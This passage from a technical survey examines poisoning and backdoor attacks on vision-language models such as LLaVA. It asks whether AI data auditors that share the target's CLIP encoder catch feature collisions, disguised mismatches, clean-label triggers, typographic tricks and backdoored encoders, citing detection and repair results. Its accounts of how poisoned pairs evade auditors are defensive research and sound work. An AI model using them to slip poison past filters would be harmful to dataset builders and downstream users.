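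Evidence from text-to-image generation supports the other half of the prediction, that a different encoder hides the poison. *Nightshade* (2023) presents an attack that shifts images' features in text-to-image models, and tests whether a separate model that scores how well an image and a text agree can detect it. At a false-positive rate of 10 percent, this check caught 89 percent of openly mismatched pairs but only 47 percent of the Nightshade pairs. The alterations had little effect on the features that the scoring model extracted, so it still scored the images as fairly good matches for their texts. The different encoder didn't hide the poison completely, though, since a check with no information would have caught only 10 percent of the Nightshade pairs.

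*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on Shadowcast itself, and one based on CLIP similarity removed none of the poisoned pairs. We would expect this from an encoder that the collision doesn't affect. The result doesn't show what a shared encoder would do, because none of the encoders the paper names is the one in LLaVA-1.5.

### A visible mismatch that F hides

An attacker can also do the reverse, pairing a photograph of O with a text about D and altering the photograph so that F places it near D. A person would notice at once that the picture and the text don't agree, but nobody looks at most pairs in a large dataset.

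*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) shows that small changes to an input can align it with arbitrary content from another modality in a shared embedding space. According to *Unaligning Everything* (2024), an attacker can make several versions of one picture that look the same to people but that CLIP matches to different texts the attacker chose.

An auditor with F misses this kind of poison, as the argument for shared failure predicts. It receives features typical of D next to a text about D, and keeps a pair that it should reject. But the poison does the attacker little good if the target has the identical frozen F, because the target receives the same features. It learns to produce a text about D from features typical of D, which is correct. If it could already describe photographs of D, it will probably assign the text a fairly high probability before training on the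 pair, and the pair will change it very little. Photographs of O have different features, and the target goes on describing them as before.

The attack becomes useful if the alteration affects the auditor's encoder but not the target's. In the table below, F′ is an encoder similar to F, and the feature values are again invented. The text about D has the features (0, 1).

| Model and encoder | Features of the altered image | Similarity to the text | Result |
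|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor with F | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.95 | Keeps the pair |
| Target with the identical frozen F | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.95 | Learns little that is false |
| Target with F′ | (0.90, 0.44) | 0.44 | Learns to describe O as D |
| Auditor with G | (0.995, 0.10) | 0.10 | Rejects the pair |

The pair is crude poison to the target with F′, which processes it as an image of O with a text about D. The auditor approved it because of a flaw that the target doesn't have. A target with an unrelated encoder would be at least as exposed. The danger with F′ is that a builder might treat two releases from one family as the same encoder and expect the protection that only an identical encoder gives.

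The same gap can open after the audit if the builder trains the target's encoder instead of freezing it. The attacker fitted the alteration to F's original weights, so it may stop working as those weights change. If it does, the image's features will return towards O, and the target will begin to learn something false from the text about D. This may not happen, because training on the image with that text pushes the encoder to keep the image's features near D. The change would have to come from training on other pairs.

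Training the encoder also makes feature collisions less effective. When Shafahi and colleagues let every layer of a small network train, a single poisoned image of a frog no longer moved the classifier's boundary. Instead, the network changed its early layers until the image had frog features again. The attack then needed about 50 images and an additional technique to reach success rates of up to 60 percent. However, *MetaPoison* (2020) describes poison for classifiers that doesn't depend on collisions. During training, it causes the feature layers to move the attacker's chosen image towards the wrong class. An auditor with a copy of the original encoder might find nothing wrong, because the harmful shift in the features happens only later.

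A difference in resolution could also make the auditor and the target respond differently to the same image. If the auditor scales images to 336 pixels and the target to 224, the software averages the pixels differently, and a finely tuned alteration may survive one scaling but not the other. The 224-pixel and 336-pixel versions of CLIP ViT-L also have slightly different weights.

A CLIP similarity filter might miss an attack even if it uses the same encoder as the target at the same resolution. An attacker might be able to move the single image vector that the filter uses towards D while leaving much of the patch information that LLaVA uses near O. The filter and LLaVA would then receive different information about the image. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* similarly warns that, in attacks on systems that generate images from an embedding, high similarity between an altered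 input and the attacker's chosen content does not prove that the system's output will match that content.

These conclusions about disguised mismatches are inferences, because *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* attacks models that are already trained and does not place the altered images in a training set. To test the conclusions, researchers could train two copies of a target on the same disguised pairs, one with the auditor's exact encoder and one with a closely related encoder, and compare the attack success rates.

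### Pairs that really match

Some poisoned examples contain no mismatch between image and caption, visible or hidden. Suppose an attacker adds the same faint pattern to photographs of dogs and gives them accurate captions that mention a dog. In this attack, called a clean-label backdoor, the target may learn to associate the pattern with the word "dog". If the attacker later adds the pattern to a photograph of a cat, the target may call the cat a dog.

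A per-pair check compares the image with the text, and here they agree. The auditor with F and the auditor with G both find a dog and a caption about a dog, so neither has a contradiction to report. Either might detect the pattern if its instructions ask about signs of tampering. Both fail on the same pairs for a reason unrelated to their encoders, so replacing the encoder wouldn't help.

Li and colleagues explain why judging pairs separately can miss such attacks. Let $z$ be a pattern that many poisoned pairs share, such as a trigger. To a first approximation, the pairs with this pattern contribute the following amount to the attacker's goal:

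$$I(z) = -\,p_z\,\langle \nabla J,\ \bar g_z\rangle$$

Here $p_z$ is the share of poisoned pairs that contain the pattern, $\bar g_z$ is the average training gradient of those pairs, and $\nabla J$ is the direction the model's weights would have to move to strengthen the attack. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient. The contribution is large if many poisoned pairs contain the pattern and they all push the model the same way. Neither condition can be checked from a single pair, so a pair can look entirely normal and still belong to an effective poisoned set.

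Their tests fit this explanation. One attack, Concept-Guided Backdoor, uses an ordinary concept in natural photographs as the trigger for a chosen phrase. Against it, VDC, an auditor that uses a vision-language model to check whether image and text match, removed 14.8 percent of the poisoned pairs and 10.0 percent of the clean ones. On CBV, a clean-label attack, VDC removed 8.0 percent of the poisoned pairs and 10.6 percent of the clean ones, no better than picking pairs at random. The CBV result should be read with some caution because the attack succeeded only 4.4 percent of the time in their reproduction, even without a filter, while Concept-Guided Backdoor succeeded about 68 percent of the time.

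*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) gives an example from text-to-image models. The attacker blends a logo into training images so that the model will later draw it without any special prompt. The logo is visible in the images, and their CLIP similarity to their texts hardly changes. People who reviewed 25 altered images and 25 originals rarely detected the altered ones. GPT-4o also rarely detected them, and it rejected them about as often as it wrongly rejected originals. Logos that were simply pasted in were easy to spot. A picture with a logo is not unusual, and only a comparison across the dataset would show that the same logo keeps appearing.

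Filters that examine image features without comparing them with the text can also perform poorly. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisons preference data, where each training example marks one answer as better than another. Three filters that used features from frozen CLIP encoders, including the ViT-L/14 type found in LLaVA, were poor at separating the poisoned images from clean ones. Peri and colleagues' near-perfect result with classifiers therefore doesn't guarantee that encoder features will expose every kind of poison.

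The next table shows what each observer gets from each kind of poison. "Sees O" means the features a model receives resemble those of O. The entries for the auditors assume the auditors' verdicts follow from those features.

| Kind of poison | Person | Target with frozen F | Auditor with F | Auditor with G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Sees D with a text about D; finds nothing wrong | Sees O with a text about D; learns to describe O as D | Sees O with a text about D; rejects | Sees D with a text about D; keeps |
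| Disguised mismatch | Sees O with a text about D; notices the error | Sees D with a text about D; learns little that is false | Sees D with a text about D; keeps | Sees O with a text about D; rejects |
| True match with a trigger | Sees a correct pair, perhaps with a faint pattern | Sees a correct pair and a pattern; learns to link the pattern to the text | Sees a correct pair; keeps | Sees a correct pair; keeps |

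The shared encoder F does not cause both the target and the auditor to fail in any row of the table. With a feature collision, F's flaw damages the target but should alert the auditor. With a disguised mismatch, the flaw misleads the auditor but leaves the target largely unharmed. With a true match, both fail, but not because of F. Real auditors can behave differently from the table, and most of the likely differences favour the attacker.

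### When the verdict doesn't follow from the features

The prediction that a shared encoder exposes feature collisions assumes a faithful auditor, one whose verdict changes when the image's features contradict the text. Let $A(F(x), t)$ be the score that the auditor gives to image $x$ and text $t$. In a very close collision, $F(x_p)$ is almost equal to $F(x_o)$, so unless the auditor is extremely sensitive to small differences,

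$$A(F(x_p), t_d) \approx A(F(x_o), t_d)$$

The right-hand side is the score for an unaltered photograph of O with the same text about D. An auditor that shares F should therefore catch close collisions about as often as it catches ordinary mismatches between the same two concepts. It might nearly always catch junk food described as a healthy meal, but it could catch a mismatch between two small dashboard lights much less often, since it may confuse them even in clean photographs. Vision-language evaluators often missed the errors that Khan and colleagues planted, so an auditor may fail to flag a mismatch even when the shared encoder gives it the evidence. A builder can audit unaltered photographs of O with texts about D to estimate how often the auditor would catch close collisions, without making any poison.

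But attackers don't need a perfect collision. An image with the features (0.80, 0.60) under F is closer to O than to D, but its similarity to the text about D is 0.60, so it passes an auditor with a pass mark of 0.5. Such an image should be weaker poison, but it may still be strong enough. Li and colleagues tested weakened versions of Shadowcast with the same number of poisoned pairs. The attack succeeded 97.2 percent of the time at full strength, 55 percent of the time when they reduced the alignment between the two concepts to 55 percent of its full strength, and 10 percent of the time when they reduced it to 20 percent. An attacker might accept the weaker effect and plant more pairs.

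There is some evidence that approximate collisions remain detectable in the target's own features. Peri and colleagues also tested the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the chosen image with several poisoned images in feature space and doesn't require any of them to match it exactly. Their neighbour filter still removed nearly all the poison, but it also removed 4.3 percent of clean images, compared with 0.6 percent for plain collisions. The experiments used different training sets, so the looser collisions may not explain all the increase.

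A different connector could matter too. If an alteration changes an image's features by $\delta$, a single-matrix connector $W$ passes a change of $W\delta$ to the language model. Two teams that train their connectors separately end up with different matrices, so the same $\delta$ might produce a large change in the target and a small one in the auditor. This effect is limited in a close collision, because the shift is about as large as the difference between a photograph of D and one of O. A connector that lost this difference would leave the auditor unable to tell the two concepts apart in clean photographs. Connectors are more likely to matter in approximate collisions, where the shift is smaller. This is also an inference that no experiment here has tested.

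The language model is a more serious concern, because it may give the supplied text more weight than the image. Suppose the auditor's score consists of 60 percent image-text similarity and 40 percent plausibility of the text on its own, and that a well-written text about D has a plausibility of 0.9. The collision from the earlier example, with a similarity of 0.31, now gets

$$0.6 \times 0.31 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.546$$

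and passes. The encoder has delivered the contradiction, but the auditor has given it too little weight. Shadowcast's texts are fluent, accurate descriptions of D, so they would probably score well on plausibility.

Many vision-language models lean on text in this way. *Words or Vision* (2025) measured how often models follow a supplied text when it conflicts with the image. The rates were usually over 50 percent, and open models followed the text more than proprietary ones. Qwen2-VL-7B, from a family that many dataset builders use for auditing, did better than most, but it followed corrupted text more often (29 percent) than correct text (13 percent). *VisualTrust* (2026) treats this bias as well established for single images and extends the question to on-screen claims in videos. A builder can't easily avoid the problem by choosing a model with good benchmark scores because, according to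 *V-FAT* (2026), most benchmarks don't cleanly separate visual evidence from what a model could guess from language.

In these studies, models answered questions with the text as additional material. An auditor has instructions to doubt the text, which may reduce the bias. A builder could also have the auditor describe the image before it receives the text, then compare the description with the text in a separate step. With a shared encoder and a close collision, the description should mention O and so explicitly contradict the text.

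That procedure still depends on the model using the image. *To See or To Please* (2026) found that some models gave the same answer when the image was blanked out or replaced with a conflicting one. One kept describing Fidelity as a multinational financial services corporation whichever image it received. An auditor that behaved like this would keep both a collision and a disguised mismatch, whether or not it shared the target's encoder.

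## Flaws that every model built on an encoder inherits

Feature collision requires an attacker to alter an image to suit the encoder, but other flaws are present in the encoder before anyone alters a training pair. The encoder may give nearly the same features to two photographs that a person would never confuse, or it may contain a backdoor from its own training. Any target model and any auditor built on that encoder inherit the flaw.

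### Photographs that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for ordinary photographs that CLIP fails to tell apart. The researchers used DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text, to judge which photographs really differ. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP ViT-L/14 and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and named them CLIP-blind pairs.

They then looked for the difference in each pair by eye and wrote questions about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right, or whether a butterfly's wings are open. The resulting benchmark, Multimodal Visual Patterns (MMVP), has 300 questions about 150 pairs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so random guessing scores 25 percent.

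GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, got 38.7 percent of the pairs right, and LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7 percent. Only GPT-4V and Google's Gemini did better than guessing. Four volunteers answered 95.7 percent of the individual questions correctly, an average of about 13 wrong answers each, so they must have got at least 91 percent of the pairs right on average.

All the models in this test date from 2023. Their scores are evidence of how an encoder's flaw can reach the models built on it, but they don't predict how well a current model would do. A builder can test the auditor they intend to use on the same 300 questions.

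To compare these models with CLIP itself, the researchers had GPT-4 sort the questions into nine kinds of visual detail, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and gave CLIP-type models a simpler test of matching two images to two texts, with 15 items of each kind. The 336-pixel CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses got 20 percent of the items right, and none of those about orientation. A SigLIP model reached 37.8 percent. A CLIP-type model with 5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's, reached only 33.3 percent.

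Across the nine kinds of detail, CLIP's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those of LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 with those of InstructBLIP, another open model built on a CLIP encoder. The correlation was also 0.79 for Google's Bard and 0.72 for Gemini, whose encoders are not public. The open models may have inherited CLIP's flaws, or some details may be hard for every encoder, much as Eckhardt and Lee's difficult inputs were hard for every program. Nine data points are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

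Changing the encoder gives better evidence that it causes some of the errors. The researchers retrained the first LLaVA on mixtures of CLIP and DINOv2 features, changing nothing else. The MMVP score rose from 5.5 percent with CLIP alone to 18.7 percent with three quarters DINOv2, while a score for following instructions fell from 81.8 to 75.8.

The CLIP encoder was not responsible for all of the errors. With the same 336-pixel CLIP encoder, the first LLaVA scored 6.0 percent and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7 percent, so improvements to the other parts and the training data made a larger difference than DINOv2 did. CLIP's features must still have contained some of the missed details. The search for pairs compared only one vector per image, and the patch vectors that LLaVA uses may retain more of the difference between the images.

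### A false claim about a detail the encoder has lost

Suppose an encoder F loses the direction a dog faces completely. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be two photographs that differ only in this respect, so that $F(x_L) = F(x_R)$, and let $t_R$ be the caption "A dog facing right". The auditor's scores are then

$$A(F(x_L), t_R) = A(F(x_R), t_R)$$

The auditor gives the same score to the false pair on the left and the true pair on the right, so any pass mark keeps both or removes both. It can still verify that there is a dog, but not the direction. For claims of this kind, its poison recall equals its false-positive rate, so it does no better than removing pairs at random. More careful instructions or a larger language model wouldn't help, because the encoder discards the information before the language model receives its input.

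The same loss limits what a target with F can learn. Suppose 100 clean captions mention a dog's direction, half of them left and half right, and the attacker adds 50 left-facing dogs with the caption $t_R$. All 150 images have the same features $z$, so training moves the target towards

$$p(\text{right} \mid z) = \frac{50 + 50}{150} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The target now answers "right" for two thirds of all dogs, whichever way they face. Its accuracy falls from 50 to 33 percent on left-facing dogs and rises from 50 to 67 percent on right-facing ones, so its accuracy on a balanced test would still be 50 percent. If the target always gives its most likely answer, it will call every dog right-facing. It can't learn to mislabel only the left-facing dogs, as the attacker intended, because its features don't distinguish them from right-facing ones, so the attack only changes how it guesses.

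Changing a guess does more harm if the guess was usually correct. Suppose F also fails to distinguish open fire doors from closed ones, and 19 of the 20 clean captions that mention a door's state describe it as closed. If the captions reflect how often doors are closed, a target that always gives the more common answer is right 95 percent of the time. An attacker who planted 19 captions with the word "open" would reverse that answer and reduce the target's accuracy to 5 percent. So few captions are enough because few clean captions mention a door's state. A real target would also draw on what it learned from other text, so the attacker would probably need more than 19.

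A target with a better encoder than the auditor's is more exposed. If its features distinguish left from right, it can learn what the attacker intended from left-facing dogs captioned as right-facing. An auditor built on an old encoder is therefore a poor check on data for a newer target. Even with the same encoder, the target might learn to use a faint difference in the features that the auditor ignores. The gap between the two LLaVA models makes this plausible.

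### Words written in images

Written text, one of the nine kinds of detail that caused CLIP trouble, is also an easy way to mislead the encoder. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed everyday objects next to sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words (for example, a clock beside the word "taxi"). For each of the 1,162 photographs, a model had to choose between the object and the word. The researchers also made a control set in which they covered the writing with the colour of the note.

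OpenAI's 336-pixel CLIP encoder chose correctly for 99.2 percent of the control images but only 33.9 percent of the images with writing. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so the encoder usually chose the written word over the object. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the writing reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

The LLaVA models in the study all use OpenAI's 336-pixel encoder and were right at least 97 percent of the time on the control set. When the images included the writing, accuracy fell to 39.5 percent for a version with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model and to about 58 percent for two others with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The largest, with 34 billion parameters, got 84.9 percent right. The susceptibility carries over from the encoder, but a stronger language model can apparently use the same features to work out that the image contains a clock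 and a note. GPT-4o, whose encoder is not public, scored 96.8 percent.

The models may not simply inherit the encoder's weakness, because a more robust encoder didn't make LLaVA-1.5 more robust when Westerhoff and colleagues tested one. They trained the model with a CLIP-type encoder of the same size that scored 74.8 percent on the misleading images by itself. The new model scored 45.5 percent on them, compared with 54.7 percent for the original. It also did worse on the control images, so the writing lowered both models' scores by similar amounts, 44 and 42 points. The researchers tested only one small language model and didn't adjust the training settings, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from other encoders.

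The team also added the instruction "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt, but it made little difference. Builders therefore can't assume that a similar instruction will protect an auditor from misleading words in images.

An attacker could exploit this by pairing the clock and its note with the caption "A taxi". Unlike feature collision, this attack requires no access to an encoder. An auditor with OpenAI's encoder may well keep the pair, and training on it would reinforce the target's tendency to favor written words over objects.

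Something similar seems to have happened without an attacker. The researchers compared models trained on CommonPool, a collection of image-text pairs from the web, with models trained only on the CommonPool pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gave a high similarity score. That encoder is very susceptible to written words, with a score of 40.1 percent.

| Model and size of pool | Accuracy with misleading word, unfiltered data | Accuracy with misleading word, CLIP-filtered data |
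|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, medium | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| ViT-B/16, large | 88.7% | 71.2% |
| ViT-L/14, extra large | 74.7% | 57.6% |

Filtering with CLIP made results about 17 points worse in the two larger pools, even though the new models were trained from scratch and shared no weights with the filter. A likely reason is that the filter favours images that contain the text of their captions, and training on those images rewards a model for reading. The writing changed the accuracy of the models from the medium pool by less than 2 points, so they had probably not learned to read, and filtering had not made them susceptible to the writing. The filter also changed the training data in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate this mechanism, but it is the closest of these measurements to a flawed auditor passing its flaw to a target.

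### An encoder with a backdoor

A builder who downloads an encoder usually has no way to check how someone else trained it. An attacker can tamper with an encoder and release it, or poison the web data on which other people will train one. In outline, the attacker wants an encoder $F^*$ that satisfies

$$F^*(x) \approx F(x), \qquad F^*(x + \tau) \approx F(x_D)$$

for any ordinary image $x$, where $F$ is the clean encoder, $\tau$ the trigger and $x_D$ an image of something the attacker has chosen. The first condition makes the encoder behave normally in tests. The second makes it produce the features of $x_D$ whenever the trigger is present, whatever the image really shows.

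In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an attack of this kind on LLaVA-1.5. The attack, BadVision, changes the CLIP encoder and uses a faint pattern across the whole image as its trigger. The language model was clean, but LLaVA's captions named the attacker's concept for 99 percent of the images with the trigger.

Suppose the concept is a stop sign, and a training pair consists of an image of an empty road with the trigger and the text "A stop sign beside the road". An auditor built on $F^*$ receives the features of a stop sign along with that text, so it should confirm the false pair. This is an inference from the captions, since the experiment did not include an auditor.

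As with a disguised mismatch, a target with the same frozen $F^*$ learns little that is false from the pair. But even if every training pair was clean, the attacker can add the trigger to any image once the target is in use and get a stop sign in the answer, so no filter on the training data can prevent the attack.

A target with a clean encoder starts without the backdoor. If it receives the features of a road with a faint pattern, paired with text about a stop sign, it may learn to link the pattern to stop signs. The auditor's backdoor would then let the attacker plant a new one in a target that had none.

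Huang, Li and colleagues built a detector that needs only the encoder and the image. It divides the image into 256 squares, covers them one at a time in random order, and computes the features after each step in the first three quarters of the sequence. If the image contains a trigger, the features hardly change at first because the trigger dominates them, then jump to those of the real content once enough of the trigger is covered. The features of a clean image change more gradually. The detector measures how far apart the first five sets of features are, multiplies that distance by a fixed factor, and uses the result as the radius for grouping all the sets. If they form more than one group, it flags the image.

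Against BadVision, the detector caught 97 percent of the images with the trigger, compared with 41 and 7 percent for two earlier methods. It also flagged 23.8 percent of clean images and took 3.2 seconds per image on one graphics card. Filtering a corpus of 17 million images, the size of FineVision, would remove about 4 million clean ones and take about 635 days on such a card. These false positives and the processing time are easier to accept for individual images that users submit than for a training set.

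Repairing the encoder avoids the need to check every image. The method of Singh and colleagues fine-tunes a poisoned CLIP model on 250,000 clean pairs with two aims. It pushes the features away from those of the poisoned model, up to a limit, while ordinary CLIP training restores the match between images and texts. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between old and new features is

$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

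The researchers set the limit at 2.15, which corresponds to a cosine of about −0.08, so the new image vectors are roughly at right angles to the old ones. A connector trained on the old features probably wouldn't work with the new ones, so a builder who repairs a shared encoder may have to retrain every model that depends on it.

The repair worked much better on some triggers than on others. With a ViT-B/32 encoder, it reduced the attack success rate from 50.9 percent to zero for a faint layer of noise, but only from 99.1 to 50.1 percent for a small striped patch. A trigger made of the word "Watermarked" in red still worked 37.3 percent of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 3 to 5 points. Using 500,000 synthetic pairs reduced the striped patch's success rate to 3.7 percent, but accuracy on clean images fell from 59.8 to 48.0 percent.

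*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a more targeted repair for CLIP models adapted to a task with learned prompts. The method reconstructs a pattern that acts like the trigger, then fine-tunes the model to label images with that pattern correctly. This brought attack success below 10 percent, but it requires full access to the model and some labelled clean images.

### The same flaw from the same data

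Two encoders with different weights can also acquire the same flaw from their training data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found a likely example that nobody seems to have planted. They trained a CLIP model on 2.3 million image-caption pairs from CC3M, a public collection of web images, and ranked the images by how isolated their features were. At the top of the list, they repeatedly found similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon".

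These pictures appeared 798 times, about 0.03 percent of the dataset. In the same study, planting a patch in 0.01 percent of the data was enough to create a backdoor that always worked, so the researchers suspected that the cake had become an accidental trigger. They searched for a pattern that would make CLIP match any image to the cake caption, and penalised patterns that covered much of the image. The pattern they found for their own model worked on 92.4 percent of test images. They repeated the search on a model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project, and that pattern worked on 98.9 percent.

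A search like this might find a pattern that misleads the model even without a backdoor. As a control, the researchers ran the search twice with a caption about a great white shark, and the patterns worked on only 45.4 and 13.1 percent of images. The comparison somewhat favours the cake search, because it started from a picture of the cake and the control searches started from random values.

The link between the two models is also indirect. OpenCLIP's model was trained on CC12M, a different collection, so the explanation holds only if CC12M contains many copies of the cake picture too. The researchers fitted a separate pattern to each model, so the two success rates don't establish that one pattern would work on both.

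Their planted triggers are clearer evidence that data can give different architectures the same flaw. They poisoned CC3M and used it to train CLIP models with two kinds of image encoder: a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and a ViT-B/16, which is a vision transformer like the encoder in LLaVA. Each row of the table compares the two encoders at the same poisoning rate.

| Poison | Share of training data | Attack success, ResNet-50 | Attack success, ViT-B/16 |
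|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen image with false captions | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint overlay of another picture | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| Faint repeating signal | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% |
| Patch on images with true captions | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% |

An auditor with a ResNet encoder and a target with a vision transformer could respond to the same trigger if both encoders learned from the same web collection. A builder who wants an auditor with different flaws therefore has to compare the encoders' training data as well as their designs.

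The architecture still matters for some triggers. Warping worked on most images with the ResNet and on few with the transformer, so a builder who used one for the auditor and the other for the target would have some protection against it. But an attacker who poisons a public collection can choose the trigger, and the faint overlay worked on at least three quarters of images with either encoder. The attacker also wouldn't need to know which encoders the auditor and the target will use, as long as both are trained on that collection.

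## How alike two encoders must be for one image to mislead both

A backdoor planted in a public dataset can affect encoders of different designs because they all learn from the same data. In a feature collision, the attacker fits the image to one particular encoder, so an auditor with a different encoder will respond in the same way only if the attack transfers.

The amount of transfer matters. Suppose that the features of O and D are at right angles, as in the earlier examples, and that a collision moves the features of a photograph of D a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards O. Its similarity to a text about D is then

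$$\cos = \frac{1-\lambda}{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2}}$$

An auditor with a pass mark of 0.5 passes the pair until $\lambda$ in its own encoder reaches about 0.63. If the alteration moves the features 95 percent of the way in the target's encoder but only 30 percent in the auditor's, the auditor's score is 0.92 and the pair passes. The auditor misses the collision because the alteration transfers weakly, so the auditor's encoder still represents the image accurately.

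In a disguised mismatch, the attacker moves a photograph of O towards D, and the auditor keeps the pair once $\lambda$ reaches about 0.37. At this pass mark, hiding a disguised mismatch from the auditor takes less transfer than exposing a collision.

Most transfer experiments use untargeted alterations rather than either kind of poison. These alterations push an image's features away from the original without aiming at any particular concept. If one transfers to an auditor, the features will probably match neither O nor D, and a competent auditor should reject the pair whatever its text. These experiments therefore measure whether an image can disturb two encoders, which is easier than making both encode it as the same wrong concept.

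### What two encoders can have in common

People call two encoders "similar" for several reasons, and a pair of encoders can fit more than one row of this table.

| What is the same | Example |
|---|---|
| The weights | The CLIP-336 encoder in two different LLaVA models |
| The starting weights, with further training | CLIP ViT-L/14 and a version fine-tuned to resist altered images |
| The architecture, with other training data | OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and a ViT-L/14 trained on CommonPool |
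| The training data, with another architecture | A ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, both trained on CC3M |
| The type of training objective | CLIP ViT-L/14 and the larger CLIP-type encoder in Qwen-VL |
| The geometry of the features | Any two encoders that place the same images close together |

The evidence is clearest when the two encoders have identical weights. In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied universal perturbations, single patterns of small pixel changes that disrupt a model's answers about almost any image. They changed each colour value by at most 16/255 and tested 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted a caption as changed if its similarity to the caption for the clean photograph fell below 0.7.

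| Model | Encoder | Captions changed, clean image | Captions changed, with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP-336 | 9.2% | 95.3% |
| LLaVA | CLIP-224 | 7.6% | 96.7% |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP | 6.9% | 99.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Its own, trained from scratch | 24.8% | 98.7% |

The clean figures are above zero because a model can give two different captions for the same photograph. The damage is similar in every row, but the team made a separate perturbation for each encoder, even for the two resolutions of CLIP, and applied it to models with that encoder. The results therefore show a serious weakness in each encoder but don't establish that one image can exploit them all.

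One perturbation did work on models that shared an encoder. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use different language models, but a perturbation made for their shared encoder, EVA-CLIP, disrupted both. A perturbation made for CLIP-336 reduced accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, from 80.0 to 0.3 percent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 56.6 to 2.1 percent for another LLaVA model with the same encoder. Builders shouldn't expect an auditor that shares the target's encoder to read altered images any better than the target does, even if the two use different language models.

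### Encoders that start from the same weights

Further training can break this link, though sometimes in only one direction. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP ViT-L/14 with FARE and TeCoA, two versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist altered images. The study put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and scored the model's captions for photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. The score, CIDEr, rises as captions come closer to those that people wrote, and it can exceed 100. The alterations were untargeted and changed each colour value by at most 8/255.

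When LLaVA-1.5 used the original CLIP encoder, images altered to mislead that encoder reduced its score from 115.5 to 3.7. With FARE as the encoder, the model scored 100.4 on the same altered images and 102.4 on clean ones. With TeCoA, it scored 92.2 on the altered images, slightly above its clean score of 88.3, probably because the clean scores came from the full dataset and the others from 500 images.

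Transfer was strong in the opposite direction. Images altered to mislead FARE reduced the score of the model with the original CLIP to 38.7, and those made for TeCoA reduced it to 22.1. Mei and colleagues suggest that faint changes have little effect on a robust encoder, so an attacker has to make changes that distort its features more deeply, and these also disturb ordinary encoders. They tracked the features during the attacks and found that images made for FARE shifted CLIP's features strongly, while images made for CLIP hardly moved FARE's.

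A builder might therefore choose a robust version of the target's encoder for the auditor. If an attacker used the original CLIP to disguise mismatched photographs, this auditor would probably still identify what they show. But it would probably also identify a collision made for CLIP as a photograph of D, as a person would, and keep it.

### Whether similar features predict shared failure

Predicting transfer from encoders' features on ordinary photographs would take less work than testing every pair of encoders with altered images. One way to compare two encoders is by which images each treats as alike. Their feature vectors can't be compared directly, since they may differ in length or arrange the same information differently.

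Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use a measure of this kind, called mutual nearest neighbours. For each image $i$ in a collection of $n$, let $N_F(i)$ be the $k$ images whose features are closest to its own under encoder F, and $N_G(i)$ the $k$ closest under encoder G. The score is the average overlap:

$$m(F,G) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_F(i)\cap N_G(i)|}{k}$$

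If three of a dog photograph's five nearest neighbours under F are also among its five nearest under G, that photograph contributes 0.6. A score of 1 means that every image has the same set of neighbours under both encoders. Two unrelated encoders would score about $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.01 for $k = 10$ neighbours and $n = 1{,}001$ images.

Because this measure is symmetric, with $m(F,G) = m(G,F)$, it cannot predict when attacks will transfer much better in one direction than the other. In the experiment with CLIP and FARE, images made for CLIP reduced the score of the model with FARE by 2 percent, while images made for FARE reduced the score of the model with CLIP by 66 percent.

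The measure also depends on which images are in the collection. FARE's training aims to give an altered image nearly the same features that the original CLIP gave the clean one, so FARE's encoder and the original CLIP should agree closely on ordinary photographs. But they respond very differently to images altered to mislead CLIP. A high score on clean photographs is therefore better evidence that two encoders will confuse the same ordinary scenes than that one altered image will mislead both.

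Another possible predictor is which part of the image each model relies on. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, mapped the most important fifth of the patches for several models and measured the overlap between maps as the number of patches in both divided by the number in at least one. Two random selections of a fifth would overlap by about 0.04 / 0.36 = 0.11 on average.

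| Maps compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L | 0.156 |
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-B | 0.095 |
| LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP ViT-L | 0.112 |
| LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP ViT-B | 0.109 |
| LLaVA-1.5 and the regions CLIP links to a caption | 0.223 |

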